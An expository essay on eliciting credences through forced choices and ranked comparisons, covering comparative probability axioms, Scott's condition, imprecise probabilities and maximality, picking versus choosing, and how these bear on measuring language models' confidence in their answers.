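# Eliciting AI systems' credences through forced choice and ranked comparisons

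## What is a credence, and what does a forced choice leave out?

A credence is a degree of belief in a claim. Philosophers and statisticians usually model it as a number from 0 (certain the claim is false) to 1 (certain it is true). Comparative confidence means being more confident in one claim than in another, or equally confident in both, with no number attached. For example, a person can be more confident of rain tomorrow than of snow next month without having a figure for either. Researchers can study these attitudes with a forced choice, a question that allows only the listed options and leaves out "equal" and "cannot say". They now give language models forced choices over many pairs, hoping the picks will show how confident a model is in one claim relative to another.

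Bayesian theories treat belief as a matter of degree and use these degrees, called credences, to help explain choices. A person's credences fix estimates of how good each option would be, and those estimates make sense of what the person does. Konek's *Comparative Probabilities* describes a long dispute over what credences are. One camp defines them in terms of betting. On this view, to have a credence of 0.7 in rain is to be indifferent between a gamble that wins 0.3 if it rains and loses 0.7 if it does not, and the other side of the same gamble. The opposing camp holds that a credence is a judgement about the world, which explains bets but does not consist in them. Konek gives the example of two people in a state of nirvana, who might care about no prospect at all and still disagree about which of two claims is likelier. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities*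 (2014) accordingly distinguishes a belief from its elicitation, and both from the believer's introspective access to it.

An event comparison is a judgement about which of two claims about the world is more likely to be true. Konek's example compares the claim that copper will cost more than £2 a pound in 2025 with the claim that nickel will cost more than £3. A self-confidence comparison is a judgement about which of one's own two answers is more likely to be right. In *Language Models Prefer What They Know*, Shrivastava, Kumar and Liang (2025) show a language model two exam questions with the answers it has already given, and ask, "Which question are you more confident in answering correctly?" The two kinds of comparison have the same logic, since "my answer to question 12 is right" is itself a claim that is true or false. But researchers can check exam answers against a key, whereas they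 may have to wait years to learn the price of copper, and may never be able to check some of the claims that people most want compared, such as what a policy would do to the distant future.

A subject asked whether X is more likely than Y can be in any of four positions, depending on whether it judges X at least as likely as Y and whether it judges Y at least as likely as X.

| Position | Is X at least as likely as Y? | Is Y at least as likely as X? | Can a forced choice record it? |
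|---|---|---|---|
| X is more likely | Yes | No | Yes |
| X is less likely | No | Yes | Yes |
| Equally likely | Yes | Yes | No |
| None of these | No | No | No |

Konek takes the last position on the two metals and is neither more, nor less, nor equally confident in the copper claim. Keynes (1921), in *A Treatise on Probability*, gives the example of a walker who sets out when the barometer is high but the clouds are black. Keynes held that rain may then be neither more likely than not, nor less likely, nor exactly as likely, and that it is "an arbitrary matter to decide for or against the umbrella". The walker must still take the umbrella or leave it, so if Keynes is right, an observer who infers an opinion about rain from that choice attributes to the walker an opinion the walker doesn't hold.

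Anyone who assigns a number to every claim has to give up the fourth position, that of not ranking two claims at all, because any two numbers are either equal or one is greater. The assumption that any two options are ranked, either one above the other or level, is called completeness. Konek reports several reasons for doubting it. People often have no opinion about which of two claims is likelier. Some philosophers make the stronger claim that people ought to have no opinion where their evidence is sparse and unspecific, because a full set of rankings would imply information that nobody has.

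The table simplifies slightly, as Konek notes. Someone who has just learned that Y entails X knows that X is at least as likely as Y. If they have no idea whether X also entails Y, the second question has no yes-or-no answer yet. A forced choice would still return "X", just as it would for someone sure that X is far likelier. A single pick also doesn't show how much likelier X seems, since credences of 0.51 and 0.50 give the same result as 0.99 and 0.01.

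### Indifference and incomparability

Indifference is judging two options exactly equal, while incomparability is judging that neither is higher and that they are not equal. Both leave a person with no preference, so behaviourist-leaning economists have doubted that the two differ. The philosopher Mark Kaplan, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, says they differ in why the person has no preference. When someone is indifferent between two options, the lack of preference is "born of a determination that they are equally preferable", whereas an undecided person has made no such determination.

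Being indifferent between two options also leads to different behaviour from being unable to compare them when one option is slightly improved, which philosophers call sweetening. Someone exactly indifferent between two holidays will take whichever comes with an extra five pounds, but someone who cannot compare them may still be unable to after the five pounds is added.

Anthony DiGiovanni, who has argued for allowing beliefs to be indeterminate, applies the idea to evidence. In his example, someone has read many confusing arguments about whether pausing AI development would lower the risk of human extinction, and has ended up with no view. The evidence includes an open letter calling for a pause, with nearly 34,000 signatures, to which the person gives a little weight. Later the letter has 40,000 signatures, which slightly strengthens the case for a pause. If the person's credence had been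 exactly 0.5, they should now think a pause more likely than not to lower the risk. DiGiovanni finds this implausible, because someone who had seen the figure of 40,000 at the outset would also have ended up with no view.

A defender of precise credences can consistently reply that the person has moved, say from 0.5 to 0.5001, and that such a small shift feels like having no view. But this implies that the person was originally so evenly balanced that even the slightest evidence would have tipped them towards one answer. Few people who say they have no idea would recognise themselves in that description. The example relies on this intuition and proves nothing to someone who lacks it, though an experimenter can run the same manipulation on real subjects.

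### Representors and maximality

Many philosophers use a set of probability functions, called a representor, to model a belief state that no single function fits. A common image is a committee in which each member has a precise opinion about everything, and the subject believes only what all the members agree on. The subject considers X at least as likely as Y if every function in the set gives X at least as high a probability as Y. If some functions give X a higher probability and others give Y a higher one, the subject does not rank X and Y.

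*Vague Credence* (Lyon 2015) describes an urn of 100 balls, of which 30 are black and the other 70 are red or blue in unknown proportion. The credence that a randomly drawn ball is black should be 0.3. For blue, the evidence allows anything from 0 to 0.7, and one school of thought takes that whole interval as the right credence. Red has the same interval, and on this view red and blue are incomparable, because some of the probability functions that fit the evidence make red more likely and others make blue more likely. Now suppose one of the black balls is marked, and compare "red" with "blue or the marked ball". Someone who had settled on 0.35 for each colour must now favour the second claim, at 0.36 against 0.35. The full set of functions still gives no ranking, because any function that puts blue below 0.345 still makes red more likely.

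Two claims with overlapping intervals are not necessarily incomparable. In the same urn, the probability of "blue" ranges from 0 to 0.7, and that of "blue or the marked ball" from 0.01 to 0.71. The intervals overlap almost entirely, yet the second claim is more likely by exactly 0.01 on every function in the set. Comparability depends on whether all the functions rank the two claims the same way, which overlapping intervals don't show.

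In the case of the AI pause, DiGiovanni supposes a representor whose probabilities for "a pause would lower the risk" run from 0.45 to 0.65. Because this interval contains 0.5, someone who reports it ranks neither the claim nor its denial above the other. The interval extends further above 0.5 than below, so the person would need stronger evidence to conclude "probably not" than "probably". If the extra signatures raise every function's probability by 0.01, the interval becomes 0.46 to 0.66. The person has learned something, but still won't rank the claim above its denial until the lowest probability passes 0.5.

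The interval was meant to avoid false precision, but it has two exact endpoints, and it is unclear why one should be 0.45 rather than 0.42. Lyon answers that credences are more like clouds than marbles. They have no sharp edges, so an interval is a useful but imperfect model of them. Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, mentions a refinement in which functions belong to the set to a greater or lesser degree. Lyon also warns that a vague report need not come from a vague belief. Someone given five seconds to estimate the chance of exactly 425 heads in 1,000 tosses will give a rough answer, even though a formula gives the precise value. People may similarly be poor at identifying their own credences, even when those credences are precise.

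Philosophers also disagree about what the set represents. In *How to Read a Representor*, Elliott identifies two prominent readings. On the first, each function shows what the beliefs would be if all their vagueness were removed. On the second, the set represents only the comparisons on which all its functions agree. The second reading is closest to pairwise elicitation, which collects only comparisons.

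A person with a representor needs a rule of choice, because an option no longer has a single expected value to maximise. Mogensen defends the plausibility of maximality, on which a person prefers option A to option B if and only if every function in the representor gives A the higher expected value. The person is indifferent only if every function gives the two the same expected value. Otherwise the person has no determinate preference and may choose either. Suppose supporting a pause is worth +1 if a pause would lower the risk and −1 if it would not, opposing it is worth the reverse, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the probability that a pause would lower the risk is 0.45, supporting it has an expected value of −0.10, and if the probability is 0.65, +0.30. Opposing it has the same values with the signs switched. No option beats another on every function, so all three are permissible.

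An Effective Altruism Forum essay, *A Note Against the Maximality Rule*, objects that this discards most of the information in the interval, because only the two extremes affect the verdict and a person with a precise credence of 0.5 would also have been free to choose any of the three options. The first point is correct in this case, since expected value is linear in probability and the functions between the extremes never change the verdict. The second holds only while no option carries a bonus. Any bonus for supporting a pause makes supporting the best option for the person at 0.5. Under the interval, supporting beats doing nothing on every function only if its bonus exceeds 0.10, and opposing would need a bonus above 0.30. The interval's lopsidedness, which the essay takes to be lost at the moment of decision, shows up in the difference between these two thresholds, although a single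 choice without bonuses does hide it.

### Questioning a language model

A language model receives a prompt, the text the researcher supplies, and writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. The researcher can have the software always take the most probable token, or draw at random according to the probabilities, so that repeated runs can give different replies. Shrivastava and colleagues took the most probable tokens to get a single confidence rating per question, and drew 15 random samples per question for a method that pools them. Where a developer discloses token probabilities, a researcher can read off the chance of "A" against "B" without sampling. That figure is the chance that the model will write "A", not a credence that A is true, and it may partly reflect position bias, a tendency to choose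 an option because of where it appears in the prompt. Researchers can also begin every comparison in a fresh context, a new conversation that contains nothing from the earlier ones, so that the model can't copy its previous answers, whereas a human subject remembers theirs and may try to be consistent with them.

The resulting confidence scores can be judged on calibration and discrimination. Scores are calibrated when they match how often the model is right, so that about 80% of the answers given at 0.8 are correct. They discriminate well when they separate right answers from wrong ones, whatever their absolute level. Shrivastava and colleagues point out that a model that gets half its questions right and reports 0.5 every time is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help anyone find the errors. A model with the same accuracy that reported 0.91 for every right answer and 0.90 for every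 wrong one would discriminate perfectly but be badly overconfident. Real scores can bunch almost as tightly. An earlier study by Shrivastava and others found that GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, gave the same 0.9 for half the examples across 12 datasets. Comparisons are one way to spread such scores out. But a ranking has no absolute level, so it can discriminate well or badly but is neither calibrated nor miscalibrated until someone converts the ranks into probabilities.

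An ordering obtained in this way raises three questions that need separate answers. The first is whether it tracks the truth, which a researcher with an answer key can settle by measuring discrimination, without a theory of belief. The second is whether it describes the subject's state of belief. A person with no view on the AI pause will still name an option under a forced choice, and may name the same one every time out of habit. The third is whether it predicts what the subject does. A model might rank its answers well on request but still pass the wrong ones to a human expert when it has to decide for itself which to have checked.

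## Which comparisons are enough to fix a probability?

After a subject has answered a long series of event comparisons, the first question is whether any probability function fits the answers and, if so, how many do. The theory of comparative probability deals with this mathematical question. It starts from a list of possible outcomes, exactly one of which will occur, such as the winners of a race. An event is a set of outcomes, so "Ash or Birch wins" is an event containing two of them. X ∪ Y is the event that X or Y happens, ∅ is the impossible event and Ω is the certain one. X ≽ Y means that the subject considers X at least as likely as Y. X ≻ Y means that X ≽ Y holds and Y ≽ X does not.

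A probability function p assigns a number of at least 0 to every event and 1 to Ω, and it adds up across events that cannot happen together. It agrees with the subject's ordering if X ≽ Y holds exactly when p(X) ≥ p(Y).

### De Finetti's axioms

The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti proposed five conditions on such an ordering, which Konek sets out.

| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
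| Completeness | X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X | Every pair of events has a ranking, possibly a tie |
| Transitivity | If X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z | Rankings carry over from pair to pair |
| Non-negativity | X ≽ ∅ | No event is less likely than the impossible one |
| Non-triviality | Not ∅ ≽ Ω | The impossible event is less likely than the certain one |
| Additivity | If Z overlaps neither X nor Y, then X ≽ Y if and only if X ∪ Z ≽ Y ∪ Z | Adding the same separate event to both sides leaves the ranking alone |

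Any ordering that comes from a probability function obeys all five. Additivity holds because p(X ∪ Z) = p(X) + p(Z) when X and Z cannot both happen, so adding Z to both sides of a comparison raises their probabilities by the same amount.

Many people's bets also appear to break the additivity axiom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Daniel Ellsberg's example of an urn that holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". If their bets show what they consider more likely, they rank red above blue but reverse the ranking when yellow is added to both. No probabilities can satisfy both p(red) > p(blue) and p(red) + p(yellow) < p(blue) + p(yellow).

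### An ordering that no probability function fits

De Finetti conjectured that his axioms were sufficient as well as necessary, so that any ordering obeying them would agree with some probability function. With four outcomes or fewer this is true. In 1959 Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg found an ordering of the events built from five outcomes, a to e, that obeys every axiom and agrees with no probability function. In Konek's presentation it contains these four comparisons:

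- {d} ≻ {a, c}
- {b, c} ≻ {a, d}
- {a, e} ≻ {c, d}
- {a, c, d} ≻ {b, e}

If a function p agreed with the top three comparisons, adding them would give p(d) + p(b) + p(c) + p(a) + p(e) > 2p(a) + 2p(c) + 2p(d). Subtracting p(a) + p(c) + p(d) from both sides leaves p(b) + p(e) > p(a) + p(c) + p(d), which contradicts the bottom comparison.

Such an ordering can still obey the axioms. Suppose a, b, c, d and e have weights 1, 2, 5, 6 and 10, and events are ranked by total weight. Four pairs of non-overlapping events tie: {d} with {a, c} at 6, {b, c} with {a, d} at 7, {a, e} with {c, d} at 11, and {b, e} with {a, c, d} at 12. Every other tie is one of these with the same outcomes added to both sides. The four ties can be broken in the directions listed above, and breaking the others to match preserves additivity. The ordering also stays transitive, because no three events have the same weight and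 so breaking the ties cannot create a cycle. A researcher who tested a subject with this ordering for cycles and failures of additivity would find none, and might wrongly conclude that the answers came from a set of credences.

### Scott's condition

Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg also found the missing condition, and in 1964 the logician Dana Scott put it in a simpler form. Van Eijck and Renne (2014), in *Belief as Willingness to Bet*, state it for a finite set of outcomes. It applies to any two equally long lists of events, X₁ to Xₙ and Y₁ to Yₙ, in which each outcome belongs to as many X's as Y's. Scott's condition is that if Xᵢ ≽ Yᵢ for every i, then Yᵢ ≽ Xᵢ for every i. A subject who considers every X at least as likely as its matching Y therefore may not consider any of them strictly likelier, because the same number of events will occur in each list whatever happens.

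In the five-outcome ordering, the events on the left of the four comparisons contain a, c and d twice each and b and e once each, and so do the events on the right. Yet the subject ranks every left-hand event strictly above its partner, which violates Scott's condition. Scott proved that an ordering on a finite set agrees with some probability function if and only if it satisfies completeness, non-negativity, non-triviality and this condition. Transitivity and additivity need not be assumed separately because they follow from these four.

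Alon and Lehrer (2012), in *Subjective multi-prior probability*, explain the idea with a ledger. Each line is a comparison, with the more likely event entered as a credit and the other as a debit. Suppose each outcome has a fixed weight and appears equally often in both columns. The columns then have equal totals, so if credit exceeds debit on one line, it must fall short on another.

Konek's account of the proof uses bets. It turns each judgement X ≽ Y into a gamble that wins 1 if X happens and loses 1 if Y happens. Someone who makes the judgement should consider this gamble at least as good as not betting, and should accept any package of such gambles. If they judge X strictly likelier, they should consider the reverse gamble worse than not betting. If an acceptable package has the same payoffs in every outcome as a package of these reverse gambles, no probability function can fit the judgements,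 since the package's expected value would have to be both negative and not negative. Scott showed that this is the only obstacle. When the two kinds of package never coincide, a flat surface separates them in the space of possible payoffs, and its orientation gives the probabilities of the outcomes.

Scott's condition covers lists of every length, so it amounts to an infinite series of axioms, as *Probing the Quantitative-Qualitative Divide in Probabilistic Reasoning* (2023) notes. For a fixed number of outcomes, only lists up to a certain length matter, and Conder and Slinko study that length in *A Counterexample to Fishburn's Conjecture on Finite Linear Qualitative Probability*. A researcher with real answers can skip the lists, write each answer as an inequality, and have a computer search for weights that satisfy them all. If the answers vary when the same question is repeated, often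 no such weights exist, which is one reason researchers use statistical models of noisy choice instead.

### Why a complete ordering can fit many functions

Scott's conditions guarantee that at least one probability function fits the comparisons, but more than one may fit. Alon and Lehrer give the example of someone who considers a coin more likely to land heads than tails. The person ranks every event, including the certain event and the impossible one. Probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 for heads both fit this complete ordering.

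The statistician Leonard Savage got a unique probability function by assuming a much richer set of events. His axiom is that whenever X ≻ Y, one can divide Ω into finitely many pieces, each so unlikely that adding any one of them to Y still leaves X likelier. A finite list of outcomes cannot satisfy this axiom. Let X be the least likely outcome that has any chance of occurring, and let Y be the impossible event. However one divides Ω, some piece contains X, and X cannot be likelier than that piece.

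Coin tosses provide the rich set of events that Savage needed. Ten tosses of a fair coin have 1,024 possible sequences, and a subject who considers them equally likely must give each a probability of 1/1,024. If the subject considers X at least as likely as a set of 400 sequences but less likely than a set of 401, p(X) lies between 400/1,024 and 401/1,024. More tosses narrow this range. Two different probability functions cannot both fit every such comparison, because with enough tosses some set of sequences will have a probability between the two values they give to X.

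*A finitistic axiomatization of subjective probability and utility* objects that Savage's theory, like an earlier one by the philosopher Frank Ramsey, needs infinitely many choices to yield a measurement, and nobody can compare infinitely many alternatives. The theorem still holds, but a finite number of precise comparisons gives an elicitor only a range for each probability, though the range may be narrow.

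### Orderings that leave some pairs unranked

All of these results assume completeness. In *Imprecise Bayesianism*, the philosopher Richard Bradley (2017) calls agents who satisfy this kind of assumption "maximally opinionated". He drops the assumption in order to say what rationality requires of people who lack an attitude to some of the prospects they face, without lowering the standard of rationality.

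Alon and Lehrer state exactly what has to replace it. For a finite set of outcomes, they require four conditions:

1. Reflexivity: X ≽ X.
2. Non-negativity: X ≽ ∅.
3. Non-triviality: not ∅ ≽ Ω.
4. Generalised finite cancellation: take two lists of events, X₁ to Xₙ and Y₁ to Yₙ, and a whole number k of at least 1. Suppose every outcome appears equally often in the two lists when Xₙ and Yₙ each count k times. Then if Xᵢ ≽ Yᵢ for every i below n, it follows that Yₙ ≽ Xₙ.

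An ordering satisfies these four conditions if and only if some representor matches it, meaning that X ≽ Y holds exactly when p(X) ≥ p(Y) for every function p in the set. The sets assumed in the previous section can therefore be derived from comparisons. Ding, Holliday and Icard (2021), in *Logics of Imprecise Comparative Probability*, credit the finite version of this result to Ríos Insua (1992).

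With infinitely many outcomes, Alon and Lehrer add a fifth condition, a counterpart of Savage's. X is robustly likelier than Y if Ω can be divided into finitely many pieces such that X with any one piece removed is still at least as likely as Y with any one piece added. The fifth condition requires that whenever X ≽ Y fails, the part of Ω outside X can be divided into finitely many pieces, each robustly likelier than ∅, such that adding any one of them to X still does not make it at least as likely as Y.

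Without completeness, the usual axioms yield a set of probability functions only if the cancellation condition is strengthened. Harrison-Trainor, Holliday and Icard, in *Inferring Probability Comparisons*, report that an incomplete ordering can satisfy the version with k = 1 and still match no set. They compare events to objects on a balance scale. If two copies of one object are at least as heavy as two copies of another, then one copy of the first is at least as heavy as one copy of the second. Under completeness this needs no separate axiom, since the only alternative is that the second object is strictly heavier, which leads to a contradiction. Without completeness, someone could accept the comparison of two copies with two copies but leave the single objects unranked, so the stronger condition has to rule this out.

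Under the strengthened condition, the subject must therefore accept whatever follows from comparisons already made. In Konek's example, a game-show contestant thinks a car is likelier to be behind door 1 than door 2, and likelier to be behind door 2 than door 3, and has no other opinions. These opinions are consistent, and many probability functions fit both, but no set of probability functions matches the ordering exactly, because every function that fits the first opinion also makes "door 1 or 3" likelier than "door 2 or 3", and the contestant has no view on that.

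Harrison-Trainor and colleagues found a simple test for which comparisons between events follow when the subject has ranked only single outcomes. Event X is at least as likely as event Y on every probability function that fits the ranking if and only if one can pair each outcome in Y with an outcome in X that the subject ranks at least as high, using no outcome in X twice. The contestant's ranking implies that "door 1 or 3" is at least as likely as "door 2 or 3", because door 2 can be paired with door 1 and door 3 with itself. The ranking doesn't settle whether "door 1" or "door 2 or 3" is more likely, because door 1 can't be paired with both door 2 and door 3, and neither of those ranks as high as door 1.

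### Three outcomes, worked through

Let A, B and C be three outcomes, exactly one of which will occur, and suppose that a subject judges A ≽ B and B ≽ C. The probabilities sum to 1 and none is negative, so the two judgements limit them as follows:

- p(A) ≥ p(B) and p(A) ≥ p(C), so 1 = p(A) + p(B) + p(C) ≤ 3p(A), and p(A) ≥ 1/3.
- p(A) ≥ p(B), so 1 ≥ p(A) + p(B) ≥ 2p(B), and p(B) ≤ 1/2.
- p(A) ≥ p(C) and p(B) ≥ p(C), so 1 ≥ 3p(C), and p(C) ≤ 1/3.

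No tighter limits are possible, because the probabilities (1, 0, 0), (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) for A, B and C are all consistent with both judgements and together reach both ends of every range.

Now the subject also judges that B ∪ C ≽ A. Then 1 − p(A) ≥ p(A), so p(A) ≤ 1/2 and p(B) + p(C) ≥ 1/2. Since p(B) ≥ p(C), p(B) is at least half of that sum, so p(B) ≥ 1/4, and (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) reaches this limit. The upper limit on C stays at 1/3, because (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) still fits, and the lower limit stays at 0, because (1/2, 1/2, 0) does too. A subject who gave the opposite answer, A ≽ B ∪ C, would have the ranges in the bottom row.

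| Judgements | p(A) | p(B) | p(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ≽ B and B ≽ C | 1/3 to 1 | 0 to 1/2 | 0 to 1/3 |
| The same, with B ∪ C ≽ A | 1/3 to 1/2 | 1/4 to 1/2 | 0 to 1/3 |
| The same, with A ≽ B ∪ C | 1/2 to 1 | 0 to 1/2 | 0 to 1/4 |

The three separate ranges summarise the set of functions but lose some of the information it preserves about the subject's judgements. For example, probabilities of 0.40, 0.27 and 0.33 for A, B and C all lie within the ranges in the middle row, but they make C more likely than B, which the subject denies.

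On a diagram that shows each probability function as a point, the functions that fit A ≽ B and B ≽ C fill a triangle, and those that also fit B ∪ C ≽ A fill only a quarter of it. Excluding the other three quarters tells us more about the subject's credences if the subject really considers "B or C" at least as likely as A. But if the subject had no view and chose "B or C" only because the question required a choice, the exclusion is unjustified.

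The subject's three judgements already imply the answer to every other comparison between events built from A, B and C, so further questions about these outcomes can't narrow the ranges unless they reveal that two events are exactly equally probable. p(A) could still be anywhere from 1/3 to 1/2.

### Lotteries as a measuring scale

To narrow the ranges further, the elicitor has to add events from outside the list. The most useful are events whose chances everyone accepts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of judging whether a rise of more than four degrees in global temperature by 2080 is more or less likely than at least one head in two tosses of a fair coin. The coin event has a probability of 3/4, so the answer shows whether the respondent's credence in the warming claim is above or below 3/4.

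A lottery with 100 numbered tickets gives a finer scale. A subject who considers every ticket equally likely to win must give each a probability of 0.01. If the subject judges A at least as likely as one of tickets 1 to 40 winning, p(A) is at least 0.40. If the subject judges one of tickets 1 to 41 winning at least as likely as A, p(A) is at most 0.41. An elicitor who halves the remaining range with each question can get within one ticket of any probability in seven questions. The matching probability is the chance of winning at which the subject switches between betting on A and taking the lottery.

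The scale depends on the subject trusting the draw and considering it unconnected with the claim. When the questions are bets, the prize must also be worth the same whether or not the claim is true. £100 buys less after high inflation, so someone offered £100 if inflation is high may prefer a £100 lottery ticket even if its chance of winning is somewhat lower than their credence that inflation will be high. The matching probability will then understate that credence.

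The procedure also assumes that the subject can rank the claim against every lottery. Take the person from the previous section whose probabilities for "a pause would lower the risk" run from 0.45 to 0.65. This person considers the claim at least as likely as a win with 45 tickets or fewer, and a win with 65 tickets or more at least as likely as the claim. The person can't rank the claim against a win with a number of tickets between 45 and 65, so the scale gives two numbers instead of one. A forced choice makes the person switch from the claim to the lottery at some point, and the answers then show a single matching probability without revealing the gap.

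Lotteries can also help identify a unique set of probability functions when a person's ranking has gaps. Alon and Lehrer point out that different sets can produce the same incomplete ranking, even with infinitely many outcomes. The functions in a set may disagree on the probability of every event that is neither impossible nor certain, which leaves no "objective measuring rod". Alon and Lehrer therefore choose the largest set that fits the ranking. They also describe an alternative by Klaus Nehring, who assumes that every event can be split into two halves to which all the functions give equal probability. The set is then unique, provided that it is convex (it contains every mixture of its members) and closed. Tosses of a fair coin, independent of the claim, provide such halves, because every function gives "A occurs and the coin lands heads" half the probability it gives A.

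### What a forced choice adds

For a rich enough set of events, completeness alone, meaning that every pair of events has a ranking, narrows a set of probability functions to a single one. Alon and Lehrer's fifth condition then becomes Savage's axiom, and the other conditions stay the same. Anyone who infers a precise credence from comparisons therefore relies heavily on the assumption that the subject had a ranking for every pair.

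The usual argument for coherence doesn't support completeness, the assumption that a person has a comparison for every pair of events. Ding and colleagues describe a result by Icard about someone who will pay a small amount to have a prize depend on the event they consider likelier, and nothing if they consider the two events equally likely. This person can end up making a strictly dominated choice, one that is worse than some available alternative whatever happens, if and only if no set of probability functions is compatible with their judgements. Avoiding the risk of such choices therefore requires comparisons that are compatible with at least one set of probability functions, but not a comparison for every pair.

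Forced choice guarantees completeness for every pair the researcher asks about, because the subject has to pick one. The researcher can still test the other axioms, since a subject can answer in cycles or violate additivity. Whether such a test catches a subject who had no ranking for some pairs depends on how the subject chooses between them. One method Alon and Lehrer describe is to compare events by the lowest probability each could have. In Ellsberg's urn, red has a probability of exactly 1/3 and blue could have a probability of 0, so the subject picks red. "Blue or yellow" has a probability of exactly 2/3 and "red or yellow" could have one as low as 1/3, so the subject picks "blue or yellow". Adding yellow to both events has reversed the choice, which violates additivity, and a researcher who asked both questions would notice.

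The other way is to pick one function from the set and answer every question from it. Suppose the subject who ranks only A ≽ B and B ≽ C settles on 0.40 for A, 0.35 for B and 0.25 for C. The answers will satisfy de Finetti's axioms and Scott's condition, and the lottery questions will yield 0.40 for A. Someone who held those exact credences from the start would give the same answers to every question.

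## Does a choice made under compulsion reveal a belief?

Adopted and genuine credences can produce identical answers, so an observer who infers credences from the answers must assume that they report a ranking the subject already had. Critics of forced choice object that the subject may have had no ranking. Some defenders reply that a rational subject always has one, and others that every subject does.

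### When the subject's answer is not on the list

Some questions leave the subject no accurate answer. If an examiner asks for the capital of Australia and accepts only "Sydney" or "Melbourne", someone who knows it is Canberra will still name one of the two, and nobody would conclude that they believed it. A person who cannot rank two claims is in a similar position when the elicitor doesn't allow "I can't say".

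The usual defence of forced choice is that life also rules out "I don't know" as an answer. A donor, for example, has to give to one charity, give to another or keep the money. The donor does have to act, but that doesn't imply that the donor considers the chosen charity more likely to do good, just as Keynes's walker can leave the umbrella at home without having an opinion about rain.

The comparison with the geography question is limited, because the person who names Sydney knows the answer is false, whereas an undecided person may have a faint leaning that a forced choice would reveal and "I can't say" would hide. Such leanings might even be accurate. But an elicitor who wants to know what the subject believes still has to distinguish a leaning from an answer that has some other cause.

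### Picking and choosing

In 1977 the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguished picking from choosing. On their definition, which Sunstein quotes in *Picking vs. Choosing*, people choose when the option they take is "determined by the differences in one's preferences over them". They pick when they are indifferent and take something anyway, as a shopper does with identical tins of soup. An observer would be wrong to conclude that the shopper thought the left-hand tin was better, even if the shopper took it without hesitation.

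This definition ties picking to indifference, so it doesn't quite cover a person who cannot compare the options. Stone (2011), in *The Concept of Picking*, uses a broader definition, in which a person picks when their reasons fail to single out an option and they must fall back on "a causal process unrelated to reasons". Reasons can fail in this way because they are exactly balanced or because they cannot be weighed against each other. *Choosing, Picking, and Reason to Choose* (2025) deals with the second situation, in which the person has reasons for each option but those reasons don't settle the choice between them.

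Consistent choices are weak evidence that a subject had a ranking, because a simple habit can also produce them. A shopper may always take the nearest tin, and a language model with a position bias may always name the claim that comes first in the prompt. Swapping the order of the claims would expose the position bias, but not a habit of naming whichever claim has the more familiar wording, since that habit would produce the same answer in either order and on every repetition.

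A forced choice can also rest on a reason unrelated to likelihood. In *Should you go with your best guess?*, DiGiovanni argues that when maximality permits several options, a person may choose among them on grounds other than their total consequences, such as a moral constraint. Someone with no view on whether pausing AI development would lower the risk of extinction might sign the open letter to keep a promise to a colleague. An observer who saw only the signature would think the signer had an opinion about pauses. Experimenters try to exclude such reasons by offering the same prize whichever claim the subject bets on. If they succeed, a subject who cannot rank the claims can only choose arbitrarily.

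DiGiovanni's central point is that preferring an estimate "when forced to give a determinate answer" does not make it the person's belief, or the belief the person ought to have. Suppose the person says, under pressure, that a pause would probably lower the risk. DiGiovanni is willing to grant that this answer is better than any other definite answer the person could have given. But that doesn't show that it is better than having no definite answer, because the question excluded that option.

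### A procedure that always returns a number

The lottery method shows how much the subject's way of picking can matter. The person in the earlier example has probabilities from 0.45 to 0.65 for the claim "a pause would lower the risk" (X). To find this person's matching probability, an elicitor starts with a lottery that has a 0.50 chance of winning and halves the remaining range after each answer.

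When the lottery's chance of winning is between 0.45 and 0.65, the person cannot rank the lottery against the bet on X and must pick one. The table compares three people who have the same representor but pick differently.

| When unable to rank the two | Chances offered, in order (%) | Range after seven answers |
|---|---|---|
| Always bets on X | 50, 75, 62.5, 68.8, 65.6, 64.1, 64.8 | 0.648 to 0.656 |
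| Always takes the lottery | 50, 25, 37.5, 43.8, 46.9, 45.3, 44.5 | 0.445 to 0.453 |
| Tosses a coin (one possible run) | 50, 75, 62.5, 56.3, 59.4, 57.8, 58.6 | 0.578 to 0.586 |

The elicitor would record credences of about 0.65, 0.45 and 0.58. Each set of answers is internally consistent. The person who always bets on X gives the same answers as someone with a precise credence of 0.65, and the person who always takes the lottery gives the same answers as someone with a precise credence of 0.45.

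Coin flips determined six of the seven answers in the bottom row, and that row's result depends on where the elicitor starts. The opening lottery has a chance of 0.50, so half of such runs will end above 0.50 and half below, even though three-quarters of the person's interval lies above 0.50. If the elicitor had opened at 0.60, half the runs would have ended above 0.60.

Asking more questions adds digits to the elicited probability without showing that the person's belief is that precise. In *You probably already like imprecise probabilities*, Clifton imagines a friend who is asked for the chance of rain tomorrow, thinks for a moment, and answers 0.50496847. Most people would find so exact a belief about the weather unreasonable, yet 27 rounds of halving would extract eight decimal places from anyone in the table.

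Each result of the procedure lies inside the person's interval, give or take the width of the final range, because nobody picks when all the functions agree. An elicitor can therefore infer that the person's credence in X is not precisely 0.30. An elicitor who also knew that the person always bet on X when undecided could read 0.65 as the top of the interval. But the answers don't show whether the person was picking or, if so, how.

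### Numbers that fit the choices

Economists and philosophers have a theoretical reason to infer beliefs from choices. Savage's theorem shows that if a person's preferences between gambles satisfy certain axioms, the person chooses as if maximising expected utility under some probability function. DiGiovanni objects to interpreting this function as the person's beliefs, arguing that the two need not correspond.

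The philosopher Lyle Zynda illustrated the gap between choices and beliefs in 2000 by rewriting probabilities on a scale from 1 to 10, so that each probability p becomes a score b = 9p + 1. Suppose a ticket pays £100 if X is true. Someone who gives X a probability of 0.4 and maximises expected value prices the ticket at 0.4 × £100 = £40. Someone else gives X a score of 4.6, then subtracts 1, divides by 9 and multiplies by the prize, which also gives £40. The scores are not probabilities, because those for X and its denial (4.6 and 6.4) add up to 11, while a certainty scores 10. But the two people will agree about every gamble, so their choices don't show which set of numbers each of them has.

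One can reply that this is a change of units, like replacing Celsius with Fahrenheit, and that probabilities are the simpler choice. The example is not a problem for comparative confidence, because the scores rank claims in the same order as the probabilities do.

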